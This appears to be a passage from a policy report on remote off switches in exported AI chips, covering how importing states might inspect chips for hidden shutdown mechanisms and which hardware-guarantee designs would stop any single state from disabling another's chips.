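In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that included a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to include strong protections against the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

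In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised chip exports to two AI companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Both companies welcomed the decision. In its announcement, the department did not mention a remote off switch or promise that the US government would never ask for one.

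The Gulf states have accepted close supervision in exchange for access. Washington could also seize or freeze the UAE's investments in a dispute. That exposure may reassure Washington about smuggling, but it does nothing to protect the UAE against a cutoff.

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure that the servers reached the right data centres. He did not object, though he acknowledged that the chips were hard to track. In July his ministry began requiring companies to obtain a permit and give at least 30 days' notice before exporting or transhipping high-performance American AI chips.

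Malaysia thus chose to police its own borders. Its permit system gives Malaysian officials the information first and lets them decide what to do about a suspicious shipment. Location checks would show whether a chip is still in its rack a year later, which the permit system can't. But Malaysia's cooperation did not spare it from BIS's licence requirement in November 2026, so its officials may reasonably ask what they would gain from a further concession.

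**India.** In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States said they would significantly increase their trade in technology, including GPUs for data centres. The statement contained no terms on tracking or disabling the chips.

Concerned about hidden access, India has since April 2025 required makers of internet-connected surveillance cameras to submit their hardware and source code for testing, a rule aimed largely at Chinese equipment. India has also seen a Western supplier cut off an Indian customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. The government wants an Indian-designed GPU, but for now India has no domestic substitute for Nvidia's best chips, and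 it has not extended the camera rule to them.

Europe's clearest objection was to limits on how many chips its countries could buy. When the AI Diffusion Rule put some EU members in a less favoured tier in January 2025, two European commissioners publicly complained that it restricted those countries' access to chips. They argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

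In a joint statement that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. Seven months earlier, the EU had publicly worried about losing access, but it accepted a promise that the United States would try to help with future deliveries and obtained no promise that chips already installed would keep running.

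## Whether a buyer can check that a chip has no hidden switch

If the EU got a written promise from Washington that the AI chips it buys contain no remote off switch, being able to check that promise would make it worth much more. A verifiable design limit is a restriction on a chip's controls that the buyer can confirm without trusting the seller. The absence of an off switch is probably the limit most importers want first, but it is one of the hardest to confirm.

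### Why absence is hard to prove

Engineers can prove that a chip has a hidden switch by sending it a message that shuts it down and having others reproduce the result. Passing tests does not prove that a chip has no switch, because even after a million tests it may contain one that none of them triggered.

More testing doesn't solve the problem of finding a hidden switch. If a chip would stop only on receiving one particular 64-bit number, an engineer who tried a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to try all 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) of them. The engineer would also have to know that the trigger was a number, and where to send it.

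A careful buyer therefore has to examine four layers inside the chip, because a switch in any one of them could stop it from working.

| Layer | What the buyer can inspect | What the buyer must still trust | What the seller would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The files that describe the circuits, if the seller shares them | That reviewers would recognise a switch | Its most valuable trade secrets, or at least the part that handles security |
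| Silicon | A few sample chips, which a detailed inspection usually destroys | That the other chips match the samples | The layout of the circuits, for comparison |
| Firmware | The source code, and whether it produces the file the seller distributes | The chip's own report of what it is running | The source code, but not the signing key |
| Updates | Each new version, before installing it | That the chip can't accept a version the buyer hasn't approved | The source code of every version, for as long as the buyer uses the chip |

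### Reading the design

Engineers use a specialised programming language to describe what a modern chip's circuits should do, and software turns this description into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire for the factory. A buyer with the original description could look for anything that halts the chip and trace what triggers it.

Nvidia does not publish this text for its GPUs, for good commercial reasons. A Chinese request to check the H200's design for backdoors would be hard to tell apart from a request for the design itself, which would be very useful to Huawei.

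A buyer could more reasonably ask to see only the part of the design that handles security. Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish designs for a root of trust, the small block of a chip that holds its secret keys, checks the signature on firmware before running it, and signs attestation reports. Google launched OpenTitan with several partners, while AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra for data-centre chips. An operating licence would probably rely on such a block, because it already checks signatures. A buyer with access to the block's design could see whether it checks for a licence and what it does when there isn't one.

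Aarne and Petrie call these projects promising but short of resources. They also warn that reviewers can miss a subtle weakness in an open design, citing DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two public American encryption standards that people have suspected the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening. They therefore suggest that designers justify every choice to reviewers from several countries, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. They think very suspicious states might still insist on helping to design a new component from the beginning.

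The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has tried to make a chip that its buyers can inspect. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes the result, a small security chip that TSMC makes with a 22 nm process. Anyone can download the design of every part that computes on data. The closed parts include the internal bus, USB circuitry, clock generator and voltage regulators. Huang compares them to wires because data should come out of them unchanged, but he concedes that nobody can definitively rule out backdoors in them.

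The comparison with wires suits Huang's purpose, which is to protect secrets. It is less reassuring for an importer worried about shutdown, because a chip stops if it loses its clock or power, even if nobody has touched the data. That importer should ask about the parts that Huang had to leave closed.

A reader of Huang's announcement looked through the published design files and pointed out a possible weakness in one of the encryption circuits. Huang had not reviewed that circuit and thought the reader could well be right. This is a good argument for open designs, but it also shows that a chip's seller may not have checked all of it.

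Buyers discourage open chip designs. Banks and governments usually want certified security chips, and according to Huang, open designs tend to score lower under certification standards such as Common Criteria because attackers can find flaws in them more easily. A government that wanted chips it could inspect might first have to change its own purchasing rules.

If a design is open and fairly small, formal verification can cover every possible input, which testing can't. In the 64-bit example, one mathematical proof could show that none of the 18 billion billion possible numbers stops the chip. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers completed their main proof in 2009 and needed about 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code.

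However, a proof covers only the specified property and the modelled part of the chip. For example, a proof that no message can stop a chip doesn't rule out a timer that stops it. Aarne and Petrie think firmware, software and the logical design of a small security processor are well suited to this kind of checking, but that physical protections against tampering are much less so.

### Photographing the circuits

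A buyer who has read the design still has to find out whether the factory followed it. Inspectors can open a chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This reveals changes made after the design was finished. If the seller put a switch in the design, the pictures will match the layout, so the comparison is of little use to an importer that distrusts the seller and hasn't read the design.

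Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on chips from four generations, from 90 nm to 28 nm (smaller numbers mean newer processes with finer circuits). One team made ten small changes to each chip's layout file so that it no longer matched the chip. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the layer underneath. Its software compared about 3.4 million logic cells, the standard building blocks of a circuit, with the altered files.

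| Generation | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the newest chip. Dust or debris on the samples caused 161 of the 517 false alarms.

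Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, applied a better method to the same photographs. They missed none of the changes, and had fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But some cells with different functions look alike in such photographs, so inspectors could still miss other changes. Engineers can identify those cells in advance, and a maker that wanted its chips to be easy to inspect could avoid using them with little downside.

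Designers can also arrange a layout to make tampering harder. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on 7 nm designs in which even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses.

AI chips are much larger than the chips in these experiments. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, whereas Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to photograph slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. The H100's finer circuits also require sharper pictures. Halving the width of each pixel would quadruple the number of pixels and increase the time to about 14 years.

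A government with 50 microscopes could finish in a little over three months. It could probably afford this for a chip that its banks and army depended on. But these experiments tested the method only down to 28 nm, a process about a decade older than the H100's.

### Seeing inside without destroying the chip

X-rays can pass through a whole chip. In 2024 a team led by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used them to image part of a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) connected the work with hardware security. However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had cut it out of the chip with an ion beam, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of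 a large building. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that these methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection and propose ways to collect the data faster.

Laboratory machines are more convenient but produce coarser images. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026). The same job had previously taken their machine about 240 hours, and they think two hours would have been enough. Even at that faster rate, one machine would take about 500 years to image an H100. The resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres would also be too coarse to show the H100's smallest features, and the team had to thin the sample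 first, so a chip checked this way would not survive.

Quicker scans can still reveal cruder additions. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) includes X-ray scans of Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre GPU, at resolutions of about 0.7 and 1.3 micrometres. At those resolutions, inspectors could look for an extra component inside the package that joins the processor to its memory, but not see individual transistors.

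With most of these methods, the buyer either examines a sample and then runs a different chip, or sends a chip to a distant laboratory and has to trust everyone who handles it on the way back. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, avoids both problems by photographing chips already on their circuit boards. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a modified digital camera can see through the back of a chip if the packaging leaves it exposed. The resolution is only about a micrometre, which is enough to measure a block of memory but not to identify a single logic gate. Huang proposes combining the pictures with tests that the chip runs on itself, because the pictures can rule out a large extra circuit that might fake the test results. The method works best with open designs, because inspectors then know what they should see.

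Supporters of built-in controls also want protection against physical tampering, which will hinder an importer's inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues say that this protection will need to be robust, possibly even against states, because otherwise a smuggler could disable a location check. The seller could hand over some samples before storing any secret keys in them, so that inspectors could open the samples without learning how to forge a chip's identity. The importer would then need to confirm that the samples matched the chips it received.

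### How many chips to open

Because detailed inspection destroys chips, a buyer has to decide how many to sacrifice. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a small random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If inspectors test a share *p* of the chips, and *n* chips are altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie's footnote describes this as the probability of sampling none of the altered chips, but that probability is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The formula gives these results when inspectors test one chip in 1,000:

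| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

With 1,000 altered chips, for instance, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognised only half, the chance would fall to 39%.

These odds look poor when only a few chips are altered. That matters a great deal for the international agreements Aarne and Petrie have in mind, because a state that wanted to cheat might need to compromise only a few devices, and a single one could be enough to steal a powerful AI model.

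An importer that fears a shutdown is in a better position, because a supplier would need a switch in most of the chips in a country's data centres to stop them. If an importer has 10,000 chips and all of them contain the switch, any chip it inspects will have it, so only one inspection has to succeed. The importer would do better to spend its money examining two or three chips very thoroughly than ten quickly.

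Importers could also share the work. Nvidia sells the H200 in many countries, so one laboratory could open a few chips for all those countries. Importers can't do this for a chip that Nvidia sells almost only in one country, as it did with the H20.

The importer should choose the samples itself, preferably from its own racks some months after delivery, because a dishonest supplier that knew which chips were going to the laboratory could send ones without a switch. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished devices to customers at random, which would make it hard to direct an altered batch to a particular country.

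### Matching the code to the chip

A chip with honest circuits will still stop if its firmware contains an instruction to stop. Programmers write firmware as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that the chip runs. Reading the source code achieves little if the binary on the chip came from different code. Reproducible builds let a buyer check:

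1. The seller gives the buyer the source code, the settings, and the exact version of the compiler.
2. The buyer compiles the code on its own computers. The seller must first have removed anything that varies from one attempt to the next, such as a date stamp.
3. The buyer compares its binary with the one the seller distributes, leaving out the seller's signature. If they are identical, the seller's binary matches the source code.
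4. The buyer asks the chip for an attestation report with a fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and checks that this matches too.

The seller keeps its signing key throughout, so the buyer can check the firmware but not change it. But the seller has to show the buyer its source code, which may contain valuable techniques for making the chip faster.

A dishonest compiler could add code that isn't in the source, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture, so the buyer should not simply accept the seller's compiler. The last step has a deeper problem, because the chip's own circuits produce the report. If the seller built those circuits to give a false fingerprint, the firmware check would be worthless. An open root of trust would be especially useful because the buyer could at least read the design of the block that signs the report.

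Nvidia has published the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent and, since 2022, of the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's kernel. But the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU comes as signed binary files, so an importer has no source code in which to check the firmware for a hidden switch.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain spent more than a decade trying to inspect a foreign supplier's products in this way. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in British telecoms networks.

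Huawei owned the centre, but Britain had a good deal of control over it. Permanent staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chose which products they examined. An oversight board with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair supervised the work, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. In 2020 the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

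The staff could read Huawei's source code, but it was harder to confirm that British networks were running that code. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the NCSC's aim for the centre "to routinely show equivalence" between the installed binaries and its own source code. Reproducible builds allow this comparison. In 2020, the centre's tenth year, Huawei met the standard for just eight product builds. It promised to do so for all official versions of the network products it sold in Britain from that December.

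The centre found a lot of bad engineering. In 2019, for example, it discovered critical flaws in fixed-line network equipment, which Huawei later repaired. Li and Soo, reporting for the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the oversight board could offer only "limited assurance" that year about managing the risks, though it ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. This should worry a buyer looking for a hidden switch, because when a product contains many careless flaws, inspectors will struggle to tell whether one of them is deliberate.

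American trade restrictions, not a discovery at Banbury, undermined the arrangement. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British business, including the centre, on its Entity List, which restricted the American goods and technology it could receive. This slowed the centre's work, and in November 2020 Huawei moved it into a new company so that it could continue. In May 2020 the United States also tightened its rule on foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Huawei would have to replace many familiar components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still provide enough assurance about some of the resulting products. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying them.

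In 2022 the UK government ordered 35 telecoms operators to remove Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the Huawei oversight committee has since ended.

Importers of AI chips could learn two things from Britain's inspections of Huawei equipment. First, inspectors can get a great deal of access if the seller wants the business badly enough, as Huawei did. Britain could also buy from Ericsson or Nokia, whereas few importers can threaten to replace Nvidia, so a group of them would probably have to ask for access together. Second, a third country can ruin an inspection programme by forcing the seller to change its products. For chips, the United States is the country most able to do this, and it is also the one importers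 are worried about.

### Why an update undoes a clean inspection

Inspectors can vouch only for the firmware version they examined. If the owner installs a new version the next day, it could contain a licence check or a location lock that the inspectors have not seen.

Inspecting every version takes a lot of work. Suppose a team needs six weeks per version and the maker issues one a month. The team can finish eight or nine of the twelve versions each year, so it has to skip some or fall further behind. If the maker shares the source code, the team could save time by reading only the changed lines. But some updates repair flaws that attackers are already using, and the importer's chips remain vulnerable while the team is reading.

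The simplest remedy is a right to refuse updates. Owners mostly have this right already, but refusing leaves known flaws unfixed. A contract could require the maker to offer security repairs separately from new features for five years, so that an importer could accept one without the other. This would help in ordinary times, but it would be another promise that the maker's government could overrule. Many devices also block a return to older firmware, to stop attackers from reinstalling versions with known flaws. An importer that accepted an update and regretted it might therefore be unable to undo it.

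A public log would help protect importers against updates aimed at one country. The maker would list the fingerprint of every firmware file it signed, and chips would reject any file that wasn't on the list. A government could still order the maker to sign a harmful update, but the maker could no longer send it to one importer in secret. Engineers everywhere could start examining it.

Requiring a second signature on updates would protect the importer better. After delivery, the importer would store its own public key in each chip, in memory that locks after one use. The chip would then accept an update only if both the maker and the importer had signed it. The importer would sign after its engineers had read the source code and reproduced the binary. Caliptra's specification already lets a chip's owner add a signature to the maker's on Caliptra's own firmware.

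The importer would gain only a veto. It could not write its own firmware or remove a location check, because any change would still need the maker's signature. A thief who stole the maker's key would also need the importer's key to use it against the importer's chips. In the earlier data-centre example, where an update might turn a location check into a lock, the importer's expected loss from a cutoff would fall from about 43 back to 24 if the second signature worked.

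An importer can also test whether a chip requires a second signature on updates, though it can't test for the absence of a switch in the same way. It can try to install a genuine update that has only the maker's signature and see whether the chip rejects it. A rejection doesn't prove that the chip has no other way in, so the importer would still want to read the design of the block that checks signatures. A second signature also doesn't help if the chip already had a switch when it arrived.

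An importer that lost its key could never update its chips again, so it would need to keep secure copies of the key in several places. A company that wanted to sell its used chips would need a safe way to transfer control to the buyer. Small importers might lack engineers who could review firmware, and would end up signing whatever the maker sent. They could pay a larger country's laboratory to do the reviews, if they trusted it.

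The US government would probably object that an importer or a smuggler could block an update that repaired a faulty location check. It could treat a long refusal as a reason for an on-site inspection, during which the chips would keep running. If several states approved updates, instead of the importer alone, one buyer would find it harder to block a repair that everyone else considered necessary.

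## Designs that stop one state from disabling another's chips

An importer may not be able to buy AI chips without any built-in controls, but it could still accept a control that the seller openly describes and that no single state could use to stop the chips. The most detailed proposals of this kind are in three April 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned. In a FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip proves compliance with agreed rules or enforces them. The reports are mainly about agreements between rival powers, but several of the limits they propose also address an importer's fear of a cutoff.

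### How the guarantee processor works

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a design that works like this:

1. The maker seals the AI chip, its memory and a smaller guarantee processor inside one enclosure.
2. Data and instructions going to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which records what the chip does.
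3. The guarantee processor signs statements based on those records. Processors in different machines can combine their records, so an owner can prove that it trained a model with less than some amount of computing without revealing the exact figure.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.
5. The guarantee processor's firmware can also enforce rules, for example by blocking training runs above a certain size. It accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them.

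The fuses should worry an importer because a blown fuse stops a chip permanently, whereas a lapsed licence stops it only until the next licence arrives. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the circuit remotely. An importer could also ask for a version without fuses. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a chip that only has to prove what it has done needs an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, but doesn't need to destroy itself.

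### A chip that can report but not stop

The simplest limit is to let the guarantee processor report but not enforce. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. The owner would know what it was proving and could refuse. If it did, the supplier state could still refuse to sell more chips, but those already installed would keep running. In the earlier data-centre example, a cutoff would therefore cost the importer 24 instead of 120.

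Such a chip could also reveal less about its location than an ordinary timing check does. It could contact a landmark server without identifying itself, time the reply, and sign a statement that it is in a permitted area. Or it could delay its own reply to the landmark. A chip in Kuala Lumpur that could reply in 2 milliseconds might wait until 18 had passed. The landmark could then establish only that the chip was within 1,800 km, which still rules out China.

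A chip's wiring and firmware both determine whether it can only report or can also be disabled. Petrie and Aarne recommend putting the guarantee processor on the AI chip's main data path, because a device there is harder to deceive. But a processor that all the data passes through can also block it. If only firmware prevents this, an update could let a processor meant only for reporting disable the chip.

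A device that only measures a chip's power use from outside can't stop the chip, although an attacker may find it easier to feed such a device false readings. Location checks only require the chip to prove its identity, so they don't need a processor on the data path. An importer that agrees to location checks can therefore reasonably refuse such a processor. If it has to accept one, it should insist on the right to refuse updates or on the second signature described earlier.

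### Licences from any one of several states

With an ordinary operating licence, one issuer can disable a chip by not renewing the licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue a valid licence. The maker would store each state's public key in the chip, and the chip would stop only if all of those states refused to issue a licence.

Suppose three states issue licences, and each has a 20% chance of refusing a particular importer. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they always act together, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single issuer. The table also shows what happens if the chip needs more than one licence.

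| Licences the chip needs | Chance it stops if the states decide independently | Chance it stops if they act as one bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 20% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% | 20% |
| All three | 48.8% | 20% |

The choice of states matters more than their number. Five allies that always refuse together leave the risk at 20%, whereas two states that decide independently reduce it to 4%. Most groups would fall in between. If there were a 10% chance of a crisis in which the three states acted together, the importer's risk would be about 2.7%, more than three times what it would be if they always decided independently.

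To see what this is worth, suppose the United States is one of the three issuers in the data-centre example. If it refuses and another state grants the licence, the importer loses 24, because it gets no new chips or support. If all three refuse, it loses 120. With independent issuers, its expected profit is:

50 − (0.192 × 24 + 0.008 × 120) = 44.4

The expected profit would be 26 with a purely American licence and 45.2 with no licence requirement. Three independent issuers therefore remove nearly all the extra harm the licence requirement causes, but three that act together remove none of it. An importer should look for an issuing state that has its own reasons to keep the importer supplied and that Washington can't easily pressure. It should also get some of its licences from that state in ordinary times, to check before a crisis that the state can issue them.

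Requiring several signatures on each licence would make it easier to disable an importer's chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which sets out Petrie's design for building licence checks into a chip's circuits, suggests that future versions could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone uses a chip. This might prevent a reckless government from starting a dangerous training run, but each body could then stop the importer's chips on its own by refusing to sign. People could describe a design as shared control whether or not it gives each body this veto, so an importer needs to ask how many refusals it takes to stop a chip.

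For several states to use Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme, it would need one change, a separate count of licence numbers for each issuer. If all the issuers shared one sequence, a hostile issuer could use the highest-number flaw described earlier to make the chip reject every other state's licences.

### Rule changes, expiry dates and deadlock

Unlike a licence, which applies to one chip, a rule in the firmware could apply to every chip. Aarne and Petrie propose that the guarantee processor accept a new rule only if every state in a small group of approvers has signed it. Any one approver could then block a rule that harmed an importer.

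Most importers would not be approvers themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which in practice would mean sharing an approval key. They do not settle how the group would decide when to use it. If it signed whenever most members agreed, Malaysia could block a harmful rule only if at least half the members opposed it. That is better than having no veto, but it would not help a country in dispute with the other members.

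The main alternative is to put new rules to a vote. If a rule needed 70 votes out of 100, a state could block it alone only if it had at least 31. Aarne and Petrie warn that a coalition could use such a system to slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state. A chip like the H20, which Nvidia sold almost only in China, would be easy to target this way.

The best protection would be a permanent rule that no later rule may add a kill switch. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the original FlexHEG concept, wanted such restrictions. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think early versions of FlexHEG probably can't provide them. Engineers would have to define "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one in any future firmware, and they could never correct a mistake in the layer that enforced the definition. A more practical option is to let owners refuse updates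 indefinitely, so they install new rules only when they benefit.

Giving each approver a veto over updates conflicts with another part of the proposal. To keep everyone on the latest rules, each update would expire, for example after three months, and a chip without a newer one would lock. The veto meant to protect the importer would then also endanger it, because any approver could lock every chip by refusing to sign the next update.

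Suppose the chips need an update every quarter, each update must be signed by three approvers, and each approver independently has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that all three sign all 20 updates over five years is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so there is about a 70% chance of at least one shutdown.

Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let fewer approvers extend the life of the existing rules when they can't all agree on new ones.

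| Signatures needed to keep the chips running | Chance of at least one shutdown in five years |
|---|---|
| All three approvers | 70% |
| Any two | 2.3% |
| Any one | 0.02% |

Letting any one approver extend the rules is the safest choice for an importer, but an approver could then publicly agree to a stricter rule while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Requiring two signatures makes that harder, but any two of the three approvers could then coerce the third by refusing to extend the rules. Aarne and Petrie also suggest preventing conflicting approvals by keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, though they leave the details to further research.

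### Computing that nobody can take away

An importer would have less to fear from an expired licence if its chips could still do some work without one. Petrie and colleagues call the rules for this fallback mode a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. One version would allow any computation on a small group of chips, as long as the group had only a slow connection to the outside world.

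Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but an outside connection that would carry only enough data for a model to answer users. An importer with 10,000 chips could run 78 of these groups. Its banks could probably keep using them to check payments, but a company that needed thousands of chips for one training run would have to stop.

The guarantee's value depends on how much computing it protects. In the data-centre example, the importer breaks even after a cutoff if its chips keep about 58% of their remaining value. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a licensing scheme from the think tank RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. If value fell in proportion, the importer would lose 119 of the possible 120, so a guarantee of "some" computing could be almost worthless.

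The fallback mode is also hard to build safely. The importer would have no guarantee if the supplier could force changes to it, but if nobody can, any loophole in it is permanent. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be too difficult for early FlexHEGs, though it might be possible in later ones.

A narrower option is to approve particular workloads permanently. Before delivery, the approving states could sign a bank's fraud-detection model, and the chips would always run that model even if every licence lapsed. But a retrained model would be a new workload and need a new signature. This option would protect a hospital that used the same scan-reading model for five years well, but a bank that retrained its model every month to catch new kinds of fraud would soon be running an outdated one if the states stopped signing.

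### Region locks that can't single out a buyer

With an ordinary location lock, whoever runs the landmark servers can disable one buyer's chips by refusing to answer them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact the landmarks anonymously, so that the operator wouldn't know which requests to ignore. They concede that the operator might then ignore every anonymous request. Each reply also has to go to a network address, which could reveal the owner.

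Even perfect anonymity would protect a company better than a country. Washington could stop all the chips in Malaysia by switching off the landmark servers nearby, without knowing who owned each chip.

Chips could instead accept landmarks run by several states, which works much like accepting several states' licences. Malaysia would be safest if it ran one of the landmarks itself. But Washington would then worry that Malaysia could move that landmark, or copy its key, and vouch for chips in China.

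### Processors built by rivals

If two rival blocs can't agree on one trustworthy guarantee processor, each could build its own. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes everything through both processors and locks if their outputs differ. A secret instruction in one processor couldn't produce a false report, because the other's output wouldn't match. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the reports, unless the rivals colluded.

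This arrangement protects the reports but makes a shutdown more likely, since either processor can stop the chip by disagreeing. If each has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden switch that someone eventually uses, the chance of a shutdown is 9.75%, nearly twice the risk with one processor. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge the danger of sabotage and suggest using three processors that decide by majority vote. A shutdown would then require sabotage of at least two processors, and the risk would fall to about 0.7%.

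An importer worried about a cutoff should therefore refuse two processors and accept three, ideally with the third from a country it trusts. All sides would still have to trust the circuit that counts the votes and the enclosure around it. Extra processors also can't remove a timer hidden in the AI chip, which would still come from a single maker.

### Why the authors expect verification to be more stable

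Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement in which chips only report would probably last longer than one in which they enforce rules. If one side broke a reporting agreement, the other could respond immediately, because its own chips would have no restrictions. Under enforced rules, a state might secretly find a way to unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and the rival would then need time to catch up.

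They support this with a simple model of two powers racing to develop AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side and winning the race is worth *U*. Losing the race and a catastrophe that harms both sides are each worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is *d*, and the side that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *p* if there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when:

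*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, neither side gains by cheating as long as *p* is below 74%. Under a reporting agreement, a quick response should keep *p* close to 50%, which makes cheating worth about 0.68. If enforced rules delayed the rival enough to raise *p* to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would fail.

The result depends on the assumption that losing the race to a rival is no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the limit on *p* would fall from 74% to about 68%. They also note that enforced rules would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of cheating, before anyone could respond.

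The argument is persuasive for two powers with similar resources. It applies less well to most importers, which can't threaten to start an AI race of their own. But it gives large powers a selfish reason to prefer chips that only report, and importers would benefit if those became the standard.

### What export enforcement would lose

Proposals for enforcing rules on AI development tend to include some power to stop chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sources that propose ways to verify or enforce international AI agreements, six of which include kill switches, operating licences or both. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not the sovereignty objections an importer would raise. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to give one country so much leverage.

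Each limit that reassures an importer takes something away from the enforcer.

| Limit | Who could still stop the chips | What export enforcement would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Nobody, unless an update adds the power | The ability to stop a smuggled chip |
| A licence from any one of several states | All the issuers together | Sanctions that any issuer opposes |
| Every approver signs new rules | Any approver, if updates expire | A quick way to close loopholes |
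| Guaranteed minimum of computing | Nobody, for small-scale work | Control over small groups of smuggled chips |
| Permanently approved workloads | Nobody, for those workloads | The chance to withdraw approval if a model proves dangerous |
| Anonymous region locks | Whoever runs the landmarks in range | The ability to shut out one buyer at a permitted site |
| Paired processors | The maker of either one | The ability to change the controls without the rival bloc |

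The conflict is sharpest when the importer is the country the controls are aimed at. Beijing would want an issuer that kept licensing its chips during a dispute with Washington. Washington wants an off switch largely for such disputes, so no choice of issuers could satisfy both.

For some other purposes, one design could serve both sides.

**Smuggling through third countries.** A chip that reports its location lets an honest Malaysian company show that it still has its chips. If the company can't show this, the US government can investigate and refuse further sales. Belfield's proposed chip agreement also uses access to future chips as its main incentive. This incentive works on buyers who expect to need more chips, but it won't deter a terrorist group that already has the ones it wants.

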